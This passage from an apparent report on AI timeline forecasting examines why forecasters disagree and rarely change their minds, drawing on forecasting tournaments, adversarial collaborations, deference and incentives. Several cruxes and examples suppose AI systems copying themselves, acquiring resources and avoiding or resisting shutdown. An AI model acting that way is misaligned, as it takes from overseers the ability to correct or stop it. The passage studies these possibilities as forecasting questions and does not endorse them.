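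| Tadepalli | Largely endorsed METR's findings | Superintelligence: unlikely in 2027 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work: median 2045 | Full automation: median 2040 |

Some forecasts moved closer together. In August, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was about two years later than Kokotajlo's, but by November both expected SAR in 2027. Patel's forecast moved from the middle of the range to much nearer the early end.

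Kokotajlo and Erdil both moved to earlier dates, and the gap between their medians shrank, but they now disagree more about how fast AI will advance. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's median was 2030 and Erdil's was 2045. Kokotajlo now expects superintelligence in 2027, so if his median is the end of that year, the gap has shrunk from 15 years to about 12 or 13. Measured from late November 2026, however, Erdil's earlier forecast implied a wait about 5 times as long as Kokotajlo's, and his new one implies a wait about 13 times as long. Their milestones differ somewhat, but probably not by enough to reverse this.

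The replies also came from only a handful of people who write about AI for a living. People who changed their minds had more reason to publish in November than people who read the report and kept their forecast, so the replies probably exaggerate how far opinion moved.

New data on November 20 did not settle the matter. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results for public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as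 Normal Technology*, was not surprised by the results.

These results fit Tadepalli's suspicion that work without clear answers will hold AI back. But they come from public models, and someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 can reply that unreleased models are better. Outsiders can't check this, for the same reason they can't check most of METR's evidence from Anthropic.

Kokotajlo and Erdil's disagreement does have a deadline. Patel summarises it as a disagreement over the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts that chance at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. If we take Kokotajlo's figure as 50%, someone who starts by giving the two forecasts equal weight should give Kokotajlo's 71% of the weight if such AI arrives in time, and Erdil's 62% if it doesn't.

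## Does structured argument bring forecasters together?

Kokotajlo and Erdil debated again in November 2026, three years after their written discussion with Cotra, and clarified their disagreement but did not end it. One conversation is a weak test of persuasion, but the Forecasting Research Institute has run two larger ones. It paid people who disagreed about AI to argue for weeks or months and recorded how their forecasts changed. Both experiments were mainly about the risk of an AI catastrophe rather than the date of AGI, and two people can agree about one while disagreeing about the other.

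### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some of the experts worked on AI, and others on nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, so that the two groups would converge on good forecasts.

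Over four stages, participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and written reasons, with prizes for good reasons. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward its accuracy, so on long-range questions participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who came closest scored best. This method, called reciprocal scoring, gives people a reason to understand opposing views but not to adopt them.

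After four months of discussion, AI experts and superforecasters were still far apart on AI risk. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side "materially moved the other's views".

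They disagreed less about dates. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the forecasts for "advanced AI", a single system that can do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test against a judge who is trying to catch it out
- answer expert questions in many fields
- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

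The median superforecaster expected this in 2060 and the median AI expert in 2046. Both groups also forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. AI experts gave this a 46% chance by 2050 and superforecasters 20.5%, so the experts' odds were about three times as high, compared with eight times as high on extinction.

Hadshar also measured how the spread of dates within each group changed. For advanced AI, the standard deviation fell by 38% among superforecasters and rose by 35% among AI experts. On the Bostrom question, it fell by 42% among superforecasters and tripled among the experts. Only nine AI experts answered the first question and five the second, so one or two people could have caused those increases. The superforecasters' figures are more reliable because they come from about 30 people, but they don't measure whether superforecasters moved closer to the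 experts.

A survey after the tournament showed that many of these views were unsettled. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, or by the end of 2072. Among the experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. When answers depend this much on how a question is asked, small changes in forecasts during a tournament are hard to interpret.

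Karger and Rosenberg's team thinks the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially on questions too distant for anyone to check their answers. In support, the team notes that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The difference between long-run and short-run forecasts could also arise without bias, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after 2030 should give ordinary forecasts for 2030 and alarming ones for 2100.

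### Eight weeks of argument

Some critics said the tournament simply hadn't tested persuasion properly. Participants had to spread their attention over 59 questions, discussion in some teams faded, and one superforecaster noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. The institute designed its next experiment to address these complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

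The sceptical group had eleven members, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group had eleven AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The two groups argued on a private forum for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

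The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
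| Sceptical group, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptical group, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth, from about 25 percentage points to 20. Measured in odds, the concerned group's median went from about 330 times the sceptics' median to about 210 times.

Most of the change in forecasts didn't come from argument. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began. Only one of the six cited something that sounds like a lesson from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who had mistyped the original figure.

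### Risk and dates pulled apart

The two groups hardly disagreed about when AI would become very capable, but they disagreed widely about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

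The groups' risk estimates were also closer over a longer period. When asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad within 1,000 years, the concerned group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%. This question changed both the deadline and the range of outcomes, but the deadline probably mattered more. When the question kept the 2100 deadline and asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity, the medians were still far apart, at 32% and 1%.

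Answers to one of the study's questions suggest that most of the disagreement about risk would remain even if both groups agreed that AI was transforming the economy. Participants considered a world in which the economy grows by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, faster than it ever has. The concerned group gave this a 43% chance and the sceptics 2%, so they did disagree about speed. But if it did happen, the concerned group would still put the risk of catastrophe much higher, at 26% compared with the sceptics' 0.5%.

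### The search for an event that would settle it

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. For the most promising ones, each person estimated how likely the event was and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated how much learning whether each event happened should be expected to change one person's view, and how much closer it should bring two people who disagree.

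A perfect crux is a question whose answer would end a disagreement, and none of the real cruxes came close to that. In the report's hypothetical example, Alice gives extinction a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%, but both think it is very likely if AI causes explosive growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so by 2030 they will agree about extinction too.

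| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens, and if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens, and if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25%, 23% | 1% | 1%, 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 30% | 28%, 17% | 5% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 6%, 32% | 3% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
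| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20%, 24% | 20% | 0.12%, 0.10% |
| US growth averages more than 4% a year | 25% | 25%, 25% | 10% | 0.10%, 0.10% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row don't have to fit together exactly.)

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer should shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. The study didn't measure how several cruxes would combine. If others were equally good and their effects compounded, halving the gap would take 13 cruxes.

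The sceptics' low starting estimates limit how much any crux can be expected to change their views. Under the rule Carlsmith used, someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%. Sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and the table supports this. A positive finding would raise their median risk estimate tenfold, but they thought such a finding very unlikely.

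AI has now solved a Millennium Prize problem, which probably settles the mathematics question. Both groups had thought such progress unlikely by 2030. Yet by their own 2023 estimates, neither group should have moved from where it finished the project, with the concerned group at about 20% and the sceptics at about 0.12%.

Better questions may exist, and McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for them in *Conditional Trees* by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions. Wording is another obstacle, because people imagine different things when they read the same question. For example, if the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may picture it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless case that technically counts.

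### Why they moved so little

Lack of effort and misunderstanding are both poor explanations for the second experiment's results. When each group listed the other's best arguments, the lists largely matched what the other group had written, although people can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength.

Sceptics and concerned participants sometimes used the same argument to reach opposite conclusions. Sceptics said that humanity was unlikely to die out by 2100 because many separate things would have to go wrong, while a concerned participant said that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Breaking an outcome into many necessary steps gives it a low probability, so the estimate depends largely on which outcome a forecaster treats as the default. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from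 the fate of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

The groups also trusted different kinds of reasoning. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas sceptics doubted that such arguments are useful for forecasting. More theoretical arguments, even good ones, would therefore do little to persuade the sceptics.

Trust in people is harder to measure, but the table gives some indication of it. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk would be 50 times as high if superforecasters changed their minds as if they didn't. A change of mind among respected alignment researchers would make no difference to the median sceptic but a large difference to the concerned group. So both groups expected to learn a lot from their own peers. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a peer's change of mind would signal surprising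 new evidence, rather than because people want to fit in. The comparison is a little unfair to the sceptics, who had hardly any room to become less worried if alignment researchers did. Neither group had an obvious claim to deference, since Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found them about equally accurate overall.

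Scientists who collaborate with their rivals can run a study and look at the result, which AI forecasters cannot do. Even so, in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of participants in such collaborations reported changing their beliefs, while 24% reported no change and about 41% said it was complicated. Eight weeks of argument about the year 2100 was therefore unlikely to produce much agreement.

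### Anonymous rounds

The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, usually brings experts' answers closer together. Experts answer a question separately and anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with some of the reasons, and the experts answer again. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to whoever is most senior or most confident.

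Structured argument doesn't stop forecasters from deferring to the group's median. Suppose five forecasters expect to wait 5, 10, 15, 30 and 60 years for AGI. If each sees that the median is 15 and moves halfway towards it, their new answers are 10, 12.5, 15, 22.5 and 37.5 years. The range has halved, though nobody has learned anything about AI. The median is still 15, so if it was wrong before, it is just as wrong now, but the group looks more certain.

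Moving towards the median can be sensible for each forecaster, as Elga's argument about equally good judges suggests. To find out whether the group has learned something, a researcher has to check whether the people who moved most had started furthest from the truth. Researchers can do this for questions with known answers but not yet for AGI, so close agreement on a date in a Delphi study would be weak evidence for that date.

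In one case from the 2022 tournament, discussion narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters but made the experts' forecasts less accurate. The experts began with much higher forecasts for the cost of the largest AI training run, then lowered them a lot during the tournament, while the superforecasters raised theirs a little. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that the forecast for 2024 was soon out of date. Costs had risen faster than expected, so the experts would have done better to keep their original numbers. They may have been persuaded by a mistaken argument rather than conforming, since the teams offered reasons for low forecasts, such as the claim that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years.

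Sarma and colleagues prefer structured disagreement to consensus because they think decision-makers need to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. The adversarial collaboration was more useful for identifying the source of disagreement than for persuasion. It showed that the two groups agreed about AI's abilities in 2100 but differed by 405 years about when AI would take over from humans, which few people would have guessed.

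The institute's LEAP panelists don't argue with one another, yet the gap between experts and superforecasters on AI's impact by 2040 halved in nine months. Some of the narrowing may be chance, and the question differs from the ones about catastrophe. But it suggests that forecasters respond more to events than to each other's arguments, as does the fact that three people lowered their estimates in 2023 because of how governments and the public had reacted.

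## What makes strongly held views resist change?

Forecasters seem to respond more to events than to arguments, but they can also explain events away. For his book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts over about two decades. When the experts were 90% confident something would happen, it happened only about 70% of the time, as he explains in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*.

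Many of the experts whose forecasts failed did not accept that they had been wrong. Some of their defences, as listed by the investment research site CXO Advisory, were that the timing was off, that the event almost happened, or that they had bad luck. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, reports that experts also said they had "made the right mistake", because it is better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for such excuses, but the experts he calls hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, still did worse than the rest. By the end, people who had been confident in their forecasts sounded sceptical of forecasting in general.

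Any of these defences can be true, since a good theory can produce a wrong date. But the experts often excused their own forecasts as near misses and almost never excused a rival's.

### "Only the timing was off"

Both sides of the argument about AI have used Tetlock's defences. In 2017 a couple of leading AI safety researchers began to argue that AGI might be five years away. People looked back on that period in the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that AI could kill everyone. One commenter called the researchers "broadly qualitatively correct", because they had seen that scaling up models would drive progress, but "obviously quantitatively too aggressive".

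That defence is fair as long as the missed forecast counts against the researchers' theory, just as the success of scaling counts in its favour. Suppose their theory gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2022, while a rival theory gave it 10%. An onlooker who initially thought the two theories equally likely should have lowered the probability of the researchers' theory to 36% when 2022 passed without AGI. The success of scaling could then raise it again.

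The clearest example on the long-timelines side is Cotra's 2020 report, whose median was about 2050. In February 2026, an Astral Codex Ten essay said this date no longer seemed plausible, but still called the report "incredibly prescient" in many ways because it had foreseen the AI boom and the importance of scaling. The essay also made the near-miss defence on the report's behalf, pointing out that correcting a single estimate would have brought the date very close to current forecasts.

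A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought 2050 was still a reasonable date for transformative AI as Cotra had defined it, and gave 2045 as a personal median. Cotra's definition was software that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast, at 20% to 30% a year. Cotra published it in 2020, so it was not an excuse invented afterwards.

Another commenter argued that if the very short forecasts also turn out to be wrong, Cotra should get credit for having resisted them, as well as blame for her own error.

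Yudkowsky dislikes all date forecasts and wrote that saying "I don't know" is better than "saying a bunch of wrong stuff". A critic replied that Yudkowsky had in effect given dates. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030, and in December 2022 he tweeted that children conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. This resembles the retreat into scepticism that Tetlock saw, except that Tetlock's experts became sceptical after their forecasts had failed, and neither of Yudkowsky's deadlines has passed.

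### People who said they were wrong

Some people do reverse themselves in public. The 2025 post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked the use of METR's time horizon graph to support very short timelines. It argued that the graph had too few points and that even a straight extension of the trend would not give AGI by 2030. The trend reached month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031, but the writer thought that inventing an important new idea takes at least a month and possibly as long as a doctorate. That suggested human-level AI sometime between mid-2030 and 2040, roughly the writer's own median.

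A commenter asked what evidence would change the writer's mind. The writer's main answer was "seeing novel insights" from language models, though METR's results holding up would also count. In 2026 the writer added a note at the top saying "It looks like I was wrong!" The note gives no reasons, but both kinds of evidence appeared that year, as AI solved open problems in mathematics and METR's time horizon kept growing.

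The writer had made this reversal easier by listing in advance the evidence that would change their mind. Without that list, each new result could have seemed too small to matter. The writer had also dropped one objection when a commenter answered it during the original discussion, and regretted the post's combative tone.

The METR graph moved people on both sides closer together. The critic called it one of the few things in two years that had shortened their timeline. Kokotajlo replied that it had left him "slightly relieved" and had helped move his median from 2027 to 2028, although most of that change had other causes.

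Two of the best-known researchers in the field also changed their minds. Convergence Analysis' 2024 review, *Timelines to Transformative AI*, reports that Yoshua Bengio once expected human-level AI to take "decades to centuries". By 2023 he was 90% confident that it would take 5 to 20 years. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate fell from 20–50 years to 20 years or less.

Hinton and Bengio may have found it easier to change their timelines than others would. Both had spent their careers on neural networks, so the results that overturned their forecasts also vindicated their research. Someone known for arguing that language models can't lead to AGI would have to give up much more to make the same change.

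### The flood that never came

The most famous account of people holding on to a failed forecast is probably false. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group, posing as believers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) they reported that after no flood came, the group became more convinced and began seeking converts. They presented this as evidence for cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts.

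Newly unsealed archives contradict this account. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Thomas Kelly (2025), an independent scholar and not the philosopher of the same name, concludes that the group had sought converts well before the predicted date and quickly gave up the prophecy afterwards. Martin recanted and the group dissolved. The researchers had also interfered by fabricating psychic messages, and Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority.

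Other researchers had already failed to find the effect. A Pentecostal group in a 1962 study didn't start seeking converts when the apocalypse it predicted didn't come, and a Baha'i group in a 1983 study shrank and lost enthusiasm. Some reviews nevertheless conclude that religious groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Kelly thinks this conclusion reflects survivorship bias, because groups that fall apart are harder to study. Two of the five groups that one such review counted as survivors had disintegrated immediately.

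Psychologists have tested cognitive dissonance in many laboratory experiments, so the theory doesn't depend on the story of Martin's followers. But that story is not a good reason to expect AI forecasters to become more certain when their predicted dates pass.

Survivorship bias could also distort impressions of AI forecasters. For example, someone who expected AGI by 2022 might have lost interest when it didn't arrive and stopped publishing timelines. The people still arguing may therefore seem more stubborn than AI forecasters as a whole have been.

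### Who joins which group

A group can hold a view firmly without any of its members resisting evidence, because people often join groups they already agree with. Suppose 1,000 computer scientists are evenly split over whether AGI will arrive within 15 years. If 8% of the 500 who expect it go into AI safety and 2% of the others do, the field gains 40 people with short timelines and 10 with long ones.

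A newcomer would find that four out of five colleagues expect AGI within 15 years, even though nobody has persuaded anybody and computer scientists as a whole are still evenly divided. The majority exists because people with short timelines were four times as likely to join. To correct for this, the newcomer should divide the 4-to-1 odds among colleagues by four, which gives even odds.

In practice, nobody knows the right number to divide by. In 2021, when his own median forecast was 2060, Lifland discounted the views of people in AI safety for this reason. That discount now looks too large.

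Some evidence suggests that AI forecasters are a self-selected group. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* argued that an unusually large share of Metaculus users work in AI or worry about its risks. That would help explain why the site's predicted dates are so much earlier than those in surveys of researchers. The users could still be right, since people who follow a subject closely may know more about it.

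It is also hard to tell why staff at AI companies hold the views they do. Anthropic's staff expect far more from AI by 2030 than the US public does. People who expect a lot from AI are more likely to apply for jobs there, and staff also see unreleased models. A survey taken at one time can't separate these causes. It would help to ask applicants for their forecasts before they start and again a year later.

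Selection probably affects academic critics too. Linguists who think people overrate language models have a reason to write about the models' failures, while those who come to expect AGI soon may leave for an AI company or a safety organisation. This is only a plausible story, though, and it lacks even the limited evidence that exists for the other groups.

Friendship narrows the range of views further. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, took technical advice from a few researchers, including Dario Amodei. Holden Karnofsky, who led the organization at the time, acknowledged in 2016 that these advisers were "close friends" he had met through charity evaluation and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He added that they weren't a representative sample of researchers and that relying on them too heavily was risky.

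People in a group often defer to its leading members. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* explains that many people give Yudkowsky's opinion extra weight because he developed many of the early arguments about AI risk and has probably thought about the subject more than anyone else. But it argues that he has made dramatic and apparently overconfident predictions about technology at each stage of his career. It concludes that his risk estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers.

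### Ten forecasts, two analyses

Deference makes agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose ten people say that AGI will arrive by 2035, but five took that conclusion from one analysis and five from another, and none of them checked it or added evidence. If the two analyses are independent, and each is twice as likely to reach this conclusion if it is true as if it is false, the ten people's agreement should raise the odds that it is true by a factor of 4, rather than the 1,024 that ten independent analyses would justify.

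If all ten forecasts rested on independent work, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the combined ratio would be 1,024, and a reader who started at 50% should end up 99.9% sure. But there are only two analyses, so the ratio is 4 and the reader should be 80% sure. The other eight forecasts add no evidence, because people who adopt an analysis's conclusion would repeat it whether or not it was right.

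An average of ten people's dates can be less reliable than an equally weighted average of the two analyses they came from. If eight people copied one analysis and two copied the other, the first gets 80% of the weight. Assuming that both analyses are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the variance of the average is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 times that of a single analysis, so the average is about as precise as one and a half independent analyses.

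Some AI forecasts have shared the same error. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published an updated version of Cotra's model that included AI's effect on its own development. This moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. Both versions projected that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for how well algorithms use it, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI later put the growth at 10.7-fold. Treating the two models as independent evidence for a date in the 2040s or 2050s would therefore have meant counting the same error twice.

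Convergence Analysis warns that similar forecasts may also come from an information cascade, in which people sensibly follow earlier speakers and stop contributing their own information. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be near or far, and forecasters announce their views one after another, each with a private clue that is right two-thirds of the time.

If the first two people both say "near", a third whose clue points to "far" has two clues against one and should also say "near". Everyone after that should do the same, because the third person's answer doesn't reveal their clue. If the first two disagree, their clues cancel out and the next person is in the same position as the first.

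Suppose people guess the answer to a question in turn, each after hearing the earlier guesses and seeing a private clue that is right two-thirds of the time. If the first two guesses agree, everyone after them has reason to copy those guesses, even when their own clue points the other way, and this starts a cascade. If the first two disagree, their guesses cancel out and the next two people start afresh. Any two clues are both wrong with probability 1/9 and both right with probability 4/9, so the group ends up wrong one time in five, however many people join. If 100 people wrote down their clues before hearing anyone else's, the majority would almost never be wrong. Forecasters can avoid cascades by recording their own view before they look at other people's.

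In 2017, Ord ran an exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford in which researchers drew their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. He reported the results in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. Eight median dates ran from 2024 to 2079, but five of them were between 2032 and 2035. The researchers worked in the same place and had surely discussed the subject, so their agreement is not fully independent. But on the day, nobody could adjust an answer to match the others.

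### Did the mood move Cotra's forecast?

Astral Codex Ten traces most of the error in Cotra's report to one number. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200%. With Epoch AI's figures in place of the old ones, Davidson's version of the model gives 2030. (A follow-up, *Open Thread 422*, highlights another possible error that a reader had noticed.)

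A reader of the essay suggested instead that social pressure might have more or less settled the answer beforehand. In that case, if Cotra had got this number right, she would have adjusted others until the date seemed reasonable again. The reader suggested the same about Carlsmith's 5% estimate of AI catastrophe, and thought it a little suspicious that Cotra and Carlsmith had both later revised their views in the direction the community was moving. The reader was accusing them only of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of deceit.

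Cotra's own account gives some support to the idea that social influence affects timelines. In her 2022 update, she wrote that very short timelines had become "a lot more common and salient" on LessWrong and in parts of machine learning, and that her own had shortened considerably too. She attributed the changes largely to more thought and conversation, and less to events. She also admitted that her 2020 probabilities "bounced around quite a lot" and that she would have given noticeably different numbers on different days, which leaves room for social influence.

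Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay, replied that he had considered this explanation and come to believe it less. Cotra had found only one usable study of algorithmic progress, so she had little freedom to choose the number. She had openly rounded the rate of progress down, but rounding it up would still have given a date much too late.

The study found that the computing power needed for a fixed result in image recognition halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra lowered that to about 30%, but the true rate was 200%. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the error in this estimate comes from relying on the study and about 30% from the adjustment, so social pressure would explain less than a third of the error even if it caused the whole adjustment.

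The reader replied that Cotra's 2022 update changed about five parts of the model, and that none of the changes was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, so other reasonable choices could have produced an earlier date in 2020. But the reader also conceded that the social pressure theory is "worryingly difficult to properly falsify". If the community's mood was a response to evidence, someone following the evidence and someone following the mood would have moved in the same direction.

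Yudkowsky makes a harsher version of the charge against Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked. He believes its staff were sincere but failed to keep their timelines from being "influenced by what plays well with our funders and friends". He counts only views from before ChatGPT, because he thinks its release changed which opinions could hurt someone's social standing.

Several people with inside knowledge disagreed, and some of them gave evidence that bears on the charge:

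- Davidson's report came out two months after ChatGPT, which might suggest that Open Philanthropy had waited for the mood to change. An engineer on the project said that the basic model existed by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT's release.
- A commenter familiar with the organisation's grants said that most of its AI safety funding went to work aimed at shorter timelines or higher risk than the published reports suggested.
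- Another commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. They took short timelines seriously but kept quiet, fearing that publicity would draw others into building AI without making them more careful.

These replies rely on people's memories, and some come from people defending their own work. If they are right, published forecasts were later than private ones, at least partly because insiders deliberately chose what to say in public. An outsider who relied on the published forecasts would then have settled on a date that was too late, even if every insider had reasoned well. In *lukeprog’s Quick takes*, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff also denies that social pressure is the main difference between himself and Yudkowsky, though he was writing about risk, not dates.

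*Mo Putera's Shortform* collects a discussion in which one person was surprised that ChatGPT had changed so many minds, since a similar model had been publicly available since January 2022. This person suggested that ChatGPT might have set off a "preference cascade", in which people who privately hold a view start to express it once they see others doing so. Someone else gave a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT was new evidence for them because their idea of what such models could do came from an early GPT demonstration about talking unicorns. Both may have happened, and a rise in the number of people who say they expect AGI soon doesn't show how many already expected it.

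### Money, status and careers

Nearly everyone who publishes an AI timeline has something to gain from it. Company leaders need investors, and safety organisations raise money more easily if the danger seems close. A critic with a sceptical readership may lose subscribers by changing sides. Yudkowsky has an interest too, since staff at Open Philanthropy told him that views like Cotra's would affect his institute's chances of funding.

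Critics of AI forecasts often accuse forecasters of opposite motives. Astral Codex Ten lists common complaints, including that forecasters put AGI far enough away that nobody can check, and that they put it close enough that they will personally live forever. Since people can find a motive for either error, a motive by itself is little evidence of which way a forecast is wrong.

Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about the title of *AI 2027*, which he thought sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term attention. Kokotajlo replied that he had for a while preferred "What Superintelligence Looks Like", and that the team would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had objected before publication. His colleagues added that the website had always presented 2027 as a plausible and roughly the most likely date, never as a confident prediction. A dramatic title attracts readers, but that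 doesn't show that the wish for readers affected the forecast.

Personal plans may attach people to a timeline more strongly than money does. The 2025 critic of the METR graph warned that people who are nearly certain of AGI by 2030 may neglect their careers and their influence in slower institutions. Someone who has already made that sacrifice would find it painful to accept a later date. A researcher who has started a ten-year project on the assumption that AGI is far away has a similar reason to resist an earlier date. Psychologists' findings about commitments that involve sacrifice make this effect seem likely, but nobody in these discussions offers evidence that it has changed a particular AI forecast.

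Money can also make people more honest, if they lose it when they are wrong. One commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* noted that Open Philanthropy's advisers had made unusually high returns by betting on faster AI progress than markets expected. Such an investor now has a reason to want short timelines to be true, but made the investment when most people expected longer ones. The investment is therefore better evidence of sincere belief than a statement made with no money at stake.

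To show that an incentive changed a forecast, an investigator would need evidence such as a private forecast that differs from the public one, or a forecast that changed when the forecaster took a new job but had learned nothing new. For most of the incentives described here, there is only an accusation of bias. The few available comparisons of private and public views don't fit the usual suspicion of hype. Anthropic's public estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research was lower than its private one, and the advisers in 2018 didn't share their short timelines publicly.

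### Do company leaders keep AGI a constant distance away?

Elon Musk said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. Critics suspect the heads of AI companies of the same habit, always predicting a breakthrough soon enough to attract money but too far off to check. Comparing a forecaster's statements from different years can test this suspicion, because if they always say AGI is the same number of years away, their forecast date moves a year later every year.

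| Speaker | Milestone | Date given | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, 2023 | AI that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Could be 2025 or 2026 | 2–3 years |
| Dario Amodei, early 2025 | A "country of geniuses" | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 | 1–3 years, at most 5 |
| Sam Altman, 2023 | AGI | Could be 2027 or 2028 | 4–5 years |
| Sam Altman, 2024 | Superintelligence | Thousands of days away | Roughly 5–25 years |

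If Amodei's two milestones are the same, his date moved about a year later in a year and a half, which is only a little slower than the constant-distance pattern. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum saw no clear difference between a generally well-educated human and a highly intelligent one, and found the change suspicious. Others replied that holding a conversation is much easier than doing original science. If they are right, we can't tell from the second date whether the first one moved.

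Altman's statements are even harder to compare, because superintelligence is a later milestone than AGI and "thousands of days" could mean anything from about 2,000 to 9,000. A prediction this vague never needs to be pushed back, since almost any date would fit it.

Ray Kurzweil, a well-known optimist, has kept the same forecast for more than two decades. Convergence Analysis notes that he predicted human-level AI by 2029 as early as 1999 and confirmed the date in March 2024, when it was 5 years away rather than 30.

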